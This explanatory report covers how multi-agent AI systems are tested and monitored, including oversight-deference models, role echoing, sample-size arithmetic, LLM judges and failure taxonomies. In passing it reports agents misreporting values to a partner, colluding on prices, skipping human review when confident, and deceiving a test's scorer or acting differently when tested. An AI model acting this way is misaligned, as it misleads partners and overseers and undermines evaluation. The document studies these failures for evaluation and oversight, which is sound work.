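They start from a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person to decide, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would do good. The person knows, but sometimes makes the wrong decision anyway. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person is, the agent prefers to wait when

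|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*

An unsure agent waits because the person's knowledge is useful to it, but a confident agent expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than their knowledge does good, so it doesn't wait.

In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, an agent waits if it values its action between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so each would wait if its campaign were the only one. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, and the total value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the campaigns run separately.

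| If the other agent... | Agent 1 prefers to | Agent 2 prefers to |
|---|---|---|
| launches its campaign | launch | launch |
| waits for the manager | launch | wait |
| scraps its campaign | wait | wait |

Both agents launching without asking is the only combination in which neither would gain by changing its own choice. If one agent waits, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

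Each agent's decision depends on what its action adds once the other has acted. For agent 1, this is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂), which has an expected value of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With that variance, the agent waits only if the expected value is below 0.16, so it launches. When the agent was alone, the expected value was 0.48, just below the limit of 0.5, so it waited.

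If the values of two agents' actions add up, the other agent's contribution cancels out, so an agent that waits when alone also waits in a group of any size. A small departure from additivity can change this result. For example, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 waits when the limit for acting without asking is 0.5. If acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, the value rises to 0.55 and the agent acts without asking.

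These results are theoretical, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test any language models. Their analysis of failures covers two agents with one overseer, who choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. It also assumes the agents calculate expected values correctly. The problem would disappear if the overseer never made mistakes, because waiting would then never turn out worse than acting.

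The proof shows only that a test with the other agent switched off is not enough. Other single-agent tests can still be useful. In the advertising example, a tester could work out the result by giving each agent three scripted partners, one for each row of the table.

However, scripted tests of one agent do not always predict what several will do. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' cyber-defence agents, each of which does best by waiting for approval if it expects the other to wait, and by acting if it expects the other to act. Testing each agent separately would show that both might wait or both might act, but not which would happen, because that depends on what the agents expect of each other.

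### Familiar weaknesses in a new setting

A sceptic could argue that these failures need no special category. A model receives its partner's message as text and could give the same reply if a tester sent that text. The weaknesses involved are also familiar. Models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with whoever they are talking to. Instructions can lose influence over a long conversation, and people often specify tasks badly. On this view, two agents that confirm each other's error are both being sycophantic. The three agents that fought over a program had incompatible orders, and the sellers that fixed prices were maximising profit as instructed.

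Research on debate gives this view some support. Bertalanič and Fortuna report in *The Cost of Consensus* that debate among copies of a model often did worse on hard benchmarks than one model working alone. They attribute this to sycophancy and the loss of disagreement, and a tester can measure sycophancy in one agent.

One of Huang and colleagues' own experiments also fits the sceptical view. Five agents, each writing once in a fixed order, had to choose a treatment for a patient. The second agent recommended the correct plan from medical guidelines. The third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The last two, an auditor and a summariser, then completed the work. When their prompts didn't mention the clinician's seniority, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong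 in all ten, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

A single-agent test could have found this risk, which Huang and colleagues treat as emergent. The auditor only reads three messages and writes a verdict, so a tester could supply the same messages from a file and get the same result.

In an experiment with two exploration drones, one agent saw the whole map and told its partner how valuable each target was, and the partner chose using only those reports. The first agent misreported values in all eight runs, for 56% of targets on average. A short script that picks the target with the highest reported value could have replaced the partner, so the experiment could have been run with only one agent.

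Huang and colleagues vary the prompts, rewards and make-up of the group in their seven scenarios on incentives and group judgement, but none compares the group with a single agent facing the same choice. The experiments show that groups can fail, but not that a test of one agent would have missed the failure.

Persona drift does not require a second agent. Ding and colleagues found it in coding sessions between a human developer and one agent. Shuffled and unrelated sessions changed the models' answers about as much as the original session did, so this kind of drift doesn't depend on two participants gradually adjusting to each other. Ding and colleagues also cite studies, including a 2026 paper by Laban and colleagues, that found models do worse when they have to use long contexts or complete tasks over many turns.

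The sceptic is probably right about many of the mechanisms, but knowing a model's weakness isn't enough to predict how often it will cause failures. A developer who knows that a model is sycophantic can't tell from that alone whether two copies will agree on a mistake in 5% of conversations or 50%. The rate also depends on the partner, as Luo and Laban's experiment with shared transcripts showed.

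Not every group failure comes from a weakness in an individual agent. In the overloaded job queue, an agent that sent more requests was responding sensibly to its incentives. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents used methods that others had discovered, so a test of one agent would have underestimated what each could do.

Repeating a single-agent test could help predict even some failures of this kind. To anticipate the identical branch names in Anthropic's game-building experiment, a developer could ask one agent for a branch name a hundred times and count the repeats. Many repeats would show that copies of the agent are likely to clash, although no single answer would look wrong. Standard tests would miss this because they score each attempt separately, without comparing them.

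The sceptical argument therefore supports improving single-agent tests more than it supports relying on the current ones. Improved tests could give agents mistaken partners, misleading histories and incomplete tasks, which a benchmark with a cooperative customer is unlikely to include.

### Predicting how well a team will perform

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to predict how well teams of agents perform. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that included web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which agents worked independently, answered to a coordinator, communicated as equals, or combined the last two. All had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

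Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the results. On data left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in performance, or 41% with a measure of ability based more closely on the tasks. At 37%, the model's typical prediction error was only about 21% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time.

The model was better at choosing among team structures. It identified the best of the five options in 87% of held-out cases. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but that may be too easy a comparison, because if one structure is usually best, a rule that always chose it would also do well.

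The statistical model needs more than single-agent test results. It also needs measurements from the teams themselves, including how many messages the agents exchanged, how much of their work overlapped and how far errors spread. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. Testing an agent alone could not reveal that difference, because it comes from the structure of the team.

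A developer who knows a single agent's score and the structure of the task can still make a reasonable guess about whether a team is worth trying before building one. When a single agent already solved more than 45% of a benchmark's tasks, adding agents tended to make performance worse. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate pieces, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than the single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

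But a forecast of whether agents will succeed at a task is little help in predicting echoing, collusion or other failures, because agents often complete their tasks even when these failures occur.

Self-play can reveal more about how agents behave, and a developer needs only one model to run it. Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that where a model ends up when it talks to itself gives some indication of how it will affect other models. But self-play still involves two agents responding to each other, so if it predicts what happens in other conversations, that supports testing interactions rather than testing agents alone.

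Self-play can also miss drift that appears with other partners. In the invented example, where *a* = 0.8, drift dies out between two copies of an agent with *b* = 0.15, so its developer's self-play test would show no problem. If that agent is paired with a more impressionable one with *b* = 0.4, the long-run factor is 0.8 + √(0.15 × 0.4), or about 1.04, and the drift grows. The second agent's developer would see the problem in self-play, since two copies of that agent have a factor of 1.2, but the two companies may never compare results.

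## Designing tests for pairs and groups of agents

A company whose agent will deal with other companies' agents can find such mismatches only by testing it with agents that the company did not build. Companies that design services for human customers can also be in this position. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a service becomes a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

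### Setting up the conversations

Suppose a hotel wants to test how its booking agent interacts with guests' agents. The tester gives each guest's agent a private goal, such as a room for one night at no more than $150, and a value for extras like late checkout. The hotel's agent has its own prices and a lowest acceptable offer. Shekkizhar and colleagues chose sales for most of their experiments partly because buyers and sellers have clearly different roles, which makes it easier to recognise when an agent switches roles.

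Some tasks should have no acceptable deal. If the cheapest room costs $170 and the guest's limit is $150, the right result is no booking, and a test that rewards completion would penalise an agent for correctly declining the deal.

Agents in a test should have the same instructions and tools as in real use. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. They suggest rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the results hold. Rephrasing would also show whether a failure comes from odd wording, such as the seller's phrases in the hotel customer's prompt.

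Testing agents only with cooperative partners is not enough, so a tester can add a partner that withholds a fact, gives contradictory instructions or has already stopped following its role. The connections between agents can also fail, so the 2026 report recommends delaying replies, corrupting messages and making a helper unavailable. The tester then checks whether the other agents contain the fault, make it worse or recover from it.

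Testers can measure failure rates at several conversation lengths in one experiment by recording the turn at which each failure begins. For example, a set of 40-turn conversations also gives the failure rates after 10 and 20 turns. Negotiations often end before turn 40, but testers can lengthen the conversation by having the agents arrange several bookings in a row.

### Scoring more than completion

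Role-keeping, the value each side obtains and completion need separate scores, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose the guest would pay up to $150 and the hotel would accept $110. Any price in between benefits both, and they have $40 to divide. At $140 the guest gains $10, or 25% of the total. Measuring gains as shares lets a tester average results across cheap and expensive rooms. If guests' agents got 50% when they kept their role and 25% when they didn't, changing roles would be associated with a $10 loss for the guest on a booking like this one.

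The total value of a deal matters as well as how the agents split it. If late checkout is worth $15 to the guest and costs the hotel $5, a deal without it loses $10 of value, whatever price the agents agree on.

Even these totals can hide how an agent bargains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (which update their estimates by the rules of probability) in the same trading game. Total gains were similar, but the language models accepted most offers, the people made concessions out of fairness, and the Bayesian agents often refused. Accepting most offers may do little harm in one game but lead to large losses against a partner that has learned to exploit it.

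Task completion is also hard to measure. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people who had played the customer judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check to be successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Later audits found errors in the benchmark's reference answers, which may explain some of this disagreement.

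### Changing only the partner

To test whether a second agent causes a failure, an experiment has to keep the model, task and conversation length the same and change only the partner. In the hotel example, the guest's agent would stay the same, since customers' agents are more prone to changing roles. Across separate runs, the clerk would be a person, a fixed script, a model that just plays a helpful clerk (the counterpart of a simulated user), or an agent with its own private goal.

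| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More failures with the private-goal agent than with the script | A partner that responds, and may itself drift, adds to the problem |
| More failures with the private-goal agent than with the helpful model | The partner's private goal adds to the problem |
| More failures with the private-goal agent than with a person | People prevent or correct the failure in some way |
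| Different results with the helpful model and a person | The model is a poor substitute for a human clerk |

Comparing agent partners only with human partners can make a failure seem to require two agents when it doesn't. Suppose the guest's agent changes roles in 30% of conversations with the hotel's agent and 5% of those with people. If the rate with a script is 28%, fixed text produces the failure almost as often as a live agent does, and a single-agent test could have found it. If the rate with a script is 5%, the failure probably depends on how the partner responds.

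Conversations of unequal length could produce a false difference in failure rates. If an agent has a 3% chance of failing on each turn, it fails in 14% of five-turn conversations and 31% of twelve-turn ones. People who lose patience and leave early would therefore seem to prevent failures. Comparing failures per turn would largely correct for this. The agent should also receive the same description of its partner every time, because a different description could change its behaviour.

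The number of human participants needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 10%, a tester needs about 60 conversations with each partner, compared with about 430 for a difference between 10% and 5%.

Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. Shekkizhar and colleagues used only agents with private goals. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. One simulated customer, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent", so role confusion can also appear in a partner meant to serve as a control.

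*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a similar experiment for negotiation research, in which one agent keeps the same personality while its counterpart is either a person or an AI. It calls the evidence so far mixed on whether people and AI systems negotiate alike, and suggests running large experiments between AI agents and using smaller human samples to correct the results. For benchmarks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* similarly recommends using simulators to compare agents widely, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

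### A scripted teammate that causes trouble

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test with scripts. Its benchmark has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. A model first attempts each task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves count towards its score. It then works in a small team with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and again with a scripted teammate that causes a problem, such as by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. In most teams, live models play the other members.

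The scripted teammate has a fixed set of lines. After each message from the model under test, other models label the message, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the teammate's next line. Every tested model therefore faces the same problem, and the teammate still reacts to what the model says.

All 18 models did worse with the difficult teammate, by 20 to 47 points. These are the scores of five of them at their default settings:

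| Model | Well-behaved teammate | Difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.6 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.5 | 51.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were about one point apart with a good teammate and 15 points apart with a difficult one. A test with a cooperative partner would have missed most of the difference between them. A script was enough to reveal it, which suggests that tests can expose such weaknesses without live interaction.

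An overall score can also hide differences between types of task. Nemotron 3 Ultra came second to last overall, but it had the highest score for conflicts in which a teammate demanded too much and threatened to leave. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8 out of 100 on these tasks. A company choosing a negotiating agent would care more about these scores than about the average.

The problem always comes from the script, so the benchmark can't show problems that live agents would start themselves, such as a price agreement or drift that each agent worsens in the other. The labels can also be wrong. Two human checkers agreed with them on 82.5% of 40 messages. A wrong label sends the teammate to the wrong line of the script, which changes the test as well as the score.

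### How many runs a clean result needs

If a pair of agents fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 38 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
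| 300 | 1% |

Shekkizhar and colleagues ran each configuration at least ten times, averaging about 38 conversations per pairing. That is enough to study a failure that occurs in a third of conversations, but not to show that a particular pair is safe.

Testing 22 models as both buyer and seller requires 22 × 22 = 484 pairings, because a model may behave differently in each role. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% for every pairing would take about 145,000 conversations. The hotel, car and supply experiments used roughly 100 model calls per conversation, so this would mean over 14 million calls for one task with one set of instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues made 250,000 calls and estimated that covering all 484 pairings would have taken about two million, even with their much smaller number of runs per pairing.

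Repeating one task many times is also less informative than it appears. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported a teammate's misconduct in every run that Wu and colleagues scored. With 30 tasks run three times each, they scored at most 90 runs. If those runs were independent, a failure rate of about 3% would still be plausible. But if runs of the same task usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to 30 independent runs, and the rate could be nearly 10%.

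Small samples produce false alarms as well. Suppose all 484 pairings fail 5% of the time and each gets ten runs. By chance, about 42 of them will fail at least twice, giving an observed failure rate of 20% or more. A tester should therefore rerun the worst pairings before deciding they are unusual.

### Testing fewer pairings

Most companies don't need to test every pair of agents. A hotel with one booking agent only has to test it with the 22 agents that guests might use, which takes 6,600 conversations at 300 per pair. Testing is harder for a developer that sells a model for many uses, but it can still run many fewer conversations than the full set of pairs would require.

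Running every pairing ten times takes 4,840 conversations and will reveal most of the common failures. A pairing that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. The tester can fix these problems before running the pairings that showed no failures hundreds of times.

For the longer runs, self-play is a sensible start because it needs only 22 pairings. The next partners to test are those that influence others most and those that yield most easily. Ko and Geiping provide some support for this choice. Six of their models debated one another in pairs, and the results formed a single order in which each model had more influence than every model after it: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. If the winner of each pair were random, such a consistent order would appear only about 2% of the time.

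This order may not carry over to a negotiation. It concerns style in debates, and two of the differences were very small. The measure also makes models with variable endings look easier to influence, which alone could create a consistent order. A tester should therefore run a short trial on the real task to find the extreme partners.

Suppose the trial shows that one model is very influential and another yields easily. Testing both of them with every model, in both roles, takes 84 pairings. Self-play for the other 20 models brings the total to 104 pairings, or 31,200 conversations. The tester can then draw 300 conversations at random from the remaining 380 pairings, for a total of 31,500. This is a little over a fifth of the number needed to test every pairing fully.

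The random sample only partly protects against a mistake in choosing the extremes. If none of the 300 conversations fails, the average failure rate of the remaining pairings is probably below 1%, but three of the 380 could still fail every time. Pairings that will handle large payments or many customers therefore deserve their own full set of runs.

Testers can't cover every possible combination in larger groups of agents. Filling five roles from 22 models gives more than five million combinations, before counting different tasks and ways of connecting the agents. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues advises testing the whole system in the arrangement the company will use, starting with few agents and a limited range of actions. It also notes that agents adapt to each other and that standards for such tests don't yet exist.

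### From simulation to limited release

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends introducing a system gradually. In their 2025 report for the institute, Reid and colleagues describe four stages:

1. Simplified simulations look for early signs of trouble.
2. Tests in an isolated copy of the working environment add realistic constraints.
3. A pilot lets a small number of agents do real work, with extra controls and closer human supervision.
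4. Full release continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

If the results from one stage disagree with those from the stage before, the company should find out why before going further. The hotel might start with simulated bookings, then test on a copy of the booking system, and then work with a few real guests' agents that have spending limits.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the tester has seen no failures, the result is zero however large the factor is. A better starting point is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the data. After 300 clean runs that rate is 1%, and a safety factor of three raises it to 3%. With 10,000 bookings a month, the hotel should be prepared for up to 300 failures a month.

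One reason for such a margin is that simulated partners tend to be more orderly and cooperative than real ones. They also share the same blind spots if the tester builds them all on one model, whereas real guests' agents will come from several developers and have instructions that the hotel has never seen. Short simulations can also miss behaviour that develops only after agents have adapted to each other's strategies.

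Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents worked on deceiving the test's scorer. Even ordinary instructions can contain clues that a task is a test. In the sales experiments, the system prompt told each agent to maximise a "utility score" and gave an internal formula that the agent must not reveal, which few travellers would write. This wording may not have affected the results, but a tester could check by running the same booking with these instructions and with a real customer's. A large difference would mean that the simulation is a poor guide to real use.

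A pilot uses real partners, but Reid and colleagues note that its extra human supervision can hide coordination failures that appear once the supervisors step back. If a person reads every booking in the pilot but nobody does after release, the pilot has tested a different system. Reducing supervision in steps and measuring the failure rate at each step would make the results more useful. Pilots are also usually too small to reveal rare failures. A pilot with 100 bookings would have about a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of bookings.

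For rare failures, the 2025 report favours deliberate attacks over more runs under normal conditions. A tester who suspects that a guest's agent might accept a false claim from a hotel's agent can make the hotel's agent state one in every conversation. This measures how the guest's agent responds, but the tester still has to estimate how often hotels' agents would make such claims in real use.

### Which developers and institutes test interaction

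Developers publish much less about how their models behave with other agents than about what those models can do alone. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards: basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses. Capability tests measure what a group can achieve, but not whether its members keep their roles or collude.

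More models have come out since then, and little suggests that the practice has changed much. Wu and colleagues, who tested several of these models, write in their introduction that most model cards still report tests of individual models, though they did not survey recent cards. Their benchmark could make tests of multiple agents easier to add. They have released 160 of its tasks and kept 80 private so that developers can't tune their models to all of them.

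System cards don't include every test a developer runs. Anthropic published its experiments on conflict, pricing and shared information as a separate study in August 2026. The study shows that a large developer can run such tests, but it doesn't show that the developer repeats them before each release. Buyers would need results from the same tests on successive models to know whether a new model interacts more safely with other agents.

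Public institutes have started to evaluate agents, though mostly one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute describes a joint exercise on evaluating agents, whose participants included Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and the European Commission. It followed exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. The exercise defined its subject as a system that uses a language model to plan, use tools and carry out tasks, which describes a single agent.

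Australia's AI Safety Institute has addressed the problem more directly by releasing the Gradient Institute's 2026 report. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) presented the report to businesses as research on what happens when their agents interact with those of partners, suppliers and customers. The report offers guidance on risks and controls but does not rank particular models. A hotel that follows it would know what kinds of tests to run, but would have to find out for itself which guests' agents cause trouble.

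## Detecting failures in large numbers of conversations

Tests before release can't catch every failure, so a company also has to look for failures in the conversations its agents hold after release. A hotel chain's booking agent might hold 100,000 conversations a month, far more than people can read. The company can record every conversation, pick out suspicious ones with automatic measures that take little compute, have a language model judge those, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. When people confirm a failure, the company can look for the turn where it began.

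### What to record

The messages alone are often not enough to detect a failure. In the hotel conversation, a price of $160 looks ordinary unless the record also contains the customer's limit of $150. A useful record includes each agent's role, goal and instructions, the model it ran on, its tool calls and their results, and the time of each message.

Each agent's copy of the conversation labels that agent's messages "assistant" and its partner's "user", so a program that merged the two copies without changing the labels would produce a conversation between two assistants. Luo and Laban avoid this by using a neutral record of who said what.

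Gaps in the record also make failures harder to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides TraceElephant, a set of failed multi-agent runs that includes what each agent received as well as what it wrote. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), these fuller records improved failure tracing by up to 76.5%.

### Cheap measures

A program can measure the length of every conversation, count repeated phrases, and compare each agent's wording with its partner's, all with very little computation. In the hotel example, it could search the messages from the guest's agent for phrases such as "we look forward to welcoming you". But an agent may have good reasons to repeat its partner's words, such as reading back a price before accepting it. Length is a weak signal, since sales conversations with echoing lasted only about one turn longer than those without it.

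In larger teams, a program can track which agents contact each other. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared pairs of runs of the same system. On average, 86% of the links between agents that appeared in either run appeared in both. A similar score for the order of the contacts averaged 65%. Because the order varies more between normal runs, a link that has never appeared before is probably a better warning sign than an unusual order.

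Asking an agent the same questions about its role before and during a conversation can reveal drift. Luo and Laban calculated it from the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer:

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the list for the first answer were (1, 0) and the list for a later one were (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the drift 0.2. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

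This measure can miss a change of role. In Luo and Laban's experiment, relabelling the speakers removed the echoing but barely reduced this drift, perhaps because an agent can answer questions about values, stress and motivation consistently while speaking in its partner's role. Asking whom the agent represents might work better. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues more broadly that current methods of turning text into numbers capture the structure of agents' reasoning poorly.

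### How accurate the echoing judge was

Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect echoing, giving it a description of both roles and a list of warning signs. They report that it agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time. Reviewers confirmed 86.7% of its flags (precision), and it flagged 95.1% of the echoing conversations (recall).

They say that people reviewed 150 conversations, but no whole number out of 150 gives 91.1%. The published figures do fit 90 conversations, 30 from each sales setting, with these counts:

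| | People found echoing | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 39 | 6 |
| Judge did not flag it | 2 | 43 |

The reviewers couldn't see the judge's verdicts, but they worked from the same prompt, so their agreement shows that people and the model applied the instructions in much the same way. It is weaker evidence that the instructions describe echoing well. The published hotel prompt lists several signs that a customer's agent is talking like hotel staff, but none that a hotel's agent is talking like a guest. This may have contributed to the finding that customers' agents echo more.

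On a shared sample, other judges flagged echoing more often than GPT-4o, which flagged 28.0% of the conversations. An open model listed as GPT-120B flagged 38.3%, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was conservative and that echoing may be more common than they reported.

However, most of GPT-4.1's extra flags were probably false by the human reviewers' standard. GPT-4.1 disagreed with GPT-4o on 20.4% of conversations, and its flag rate was 18.2 points higher, so GPT-4.1 alone flagged about 19% of the sample and GPT-4o alone flagged about 1%. If GPT-4.1's extra flags were correct, about a quarter of the conversations GPT-4o passed would contain echoing, and the reviewers should have found around 12 cases among the 45 they read, but they found two. This comparison is uncertain because the reviewers' sample may have differed from the one used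 to compare the models.

### Why most flags can be false when failures are rare

Half of the conversations in the reviewed sample were flagged and half were not, which does not match the proportions in practice. If the judge flags 28% of all conversations, as it did in the shared sample, then 24.3% of conversations are correctly flagged (0.28 × 39/45), 3.7% are falsely flagged, and 3.2% contain echoing that the judge missed (0.72 × 2/45). The judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches, is therefore 24.3 / (24.3 + 3.2), or about 0.88. This is recall, corrected for the way the sample was drawn. The judge's specificity, the share of normal conversations it passes, is about 0.95.

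A judge this good would still be of little use by itself for finding a rare failure. If 1 conversation in 1,000 fails, a month of 100,000 conversations contains 100 failures. The judge catches 88 of them but also flags about 5,000 of the 99,900 normal conversations. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged conversations are real failures, and people would need more than 400 hours to read all the flagged conversations at five minutes each.

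The same effect may explain why people confirmed nearly all the flags from Luo and Laban's judge with shared transcripts but none after relabelling. The published precision, recall and agreement are consistent only if about 86% of the first set contained echoing. The judge would then have wrongly flagged about 15% of the conversations without echoing, though there must have been few such conversations. After relabelling, it flagged 3–24% of conversations. So the judge may have raised false alarms at about the same rate both times, but the second time there was no real echoing to find.

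### What a second stage adds

A filter that takes little compute can remove most normal conversations before they reach the judge. In the table, we assume that the filter catches 90% of failures and lets through 10% of normal conversations, and that the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the filter's errors.

| Method | Real failures flagged, out of 100 | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
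|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 88 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| Filter, then judge | 79 | 500 | 14% |
| Filter, judge, then a second judge | 70 | 25 | 74% |

Each stage also loses some real failures, so adding stages is worthwhile only when reading false flags costs more than missing a few cases.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In the echoing study, GPT-120B cleared only about 0.4% of the sample that GPT-4o had flagged. If GPT-4o's false flags made up 3.7% of that sample, GPT-120B must have repeated roughly nine-tenths of them. Human reviewers, or a different kind of check, would remove more of the false flags. For a booking, a program could check whether the customer's agent ever accepted the price.

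### Estimating how often failures occur

A company can correct a judge's flag rate for its known errors. If a fraction *p* of conversations fail, the flag rate *f* is

*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.95, a flag rate of 28% implies that 27.7% of conversations fail, while a flag rate of 6% implies 1.2%. At 4%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed specificity is too low for that set of conversations.

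The correction works poorly for rare failures because the estimate of specificity is too imprecise. The estimate is based on six false flags, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.90 to 0.98. If the judge flags 6% of conversations, a specificity of 0.98 implies that nearly 5% of all conversations fail, and 0.90 implies an impossible negative failure rate. The judge's precision also varied from 0.80 in car sales to 0.93 in supply orders, so a company would have to measure it again in each setting.

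Reading unflagged conversations is also essential, but a small random sample provides little evidence about rare failures. If people read 300 and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be 1%, ten times the overall rate in the example. A company can measure sensitivity more directly by adding conversations with known failures and counting how many the detector catches.

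Planted failures may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark that mixes errors researchers planted with errors agents made themselves. A simple program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on the planted errors made up for worse results on the natural ones. Natural failures saved from earlier months would therefore make better test cases than planted ones.

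### Sorting failures into types

Grouping confirmed failures by type can help a company decide what to fix first. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used list of 14 failure types in three groups. Specification problems include repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Verification problems include stopping too early and checking results badly.

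Cemri and colleagues did not start with a fixed list. Annotators read more than 150 records from five systems, named the problems they saw, and compared and merged the names until new records added nothing. Three of them then labelled the same five records independently and compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

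The echoing judge agreed with people 91.1% of the time when chance would give 50%, so its kappa is (0.911 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.82. The MAST annotators began with a kappa of 0.24, which is very low for experienced people using the same list. They reached 0.88 after revising the definitions and labelling more records. Staff at a company that adopts the list will probably need similar practice. OpenAI's o1, used later as an automatic judge, reached 0.77 against the experts.

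MAST covers only some of the important failures between agents. It counts a run as failed when the system doesn't achieve its task, so it would not count a customer's agent that changes roles and still completes a booking. Disobeying a role is one of its categories, but made up less than 2% of the failures found. The systems studied were teams with shared goals, mostly running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and agents with private goals may fail differently. The proportions are also rough, because one diagram in the April 2025 version puts verification problems at 21% of failures and another puts them at 31%.

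Later work has added data to MAST and found gaps in its failure types. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes an expanded MAST dataset with more than 1,600 labelled records. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case where forecasting agents settled on a midpoint to reach consensus, a failure that matched no single MAST type.

Finding rare types of failure takes large samples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained about 81% of the types, and samples of 500 contained about 95%. Sycophancy and poor information sharing were among the last to appear, though both can help a false belief spread through a group. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes software that derives failure types from each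 system's own records instead of using a fixed list. These types matched expert labels better than a benchmark's own handmade list did, but they can't include a failure that is missing from the records.

### Failures that give no error signal

Ordinary software monitoring looks for crashes, time-outs and empty results. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, about 75% of failures produced none of these. Incomplete or overly vague answers made up 48% of failures, and wrong facts another 28%. Empty answers made up 16%, crashes 6% and time-outs 2%. The systems ran on small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and a language model assigned the categories, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

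A judge that reads only the agents' messages can miss failures that ordinary monitoring would catch. In some runs, one agent found the right answer but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. The judge could mark such a run as a success because the right answer appears in the messages. Giving the judge the system's error messages and timings as well helps prevent this mistake.

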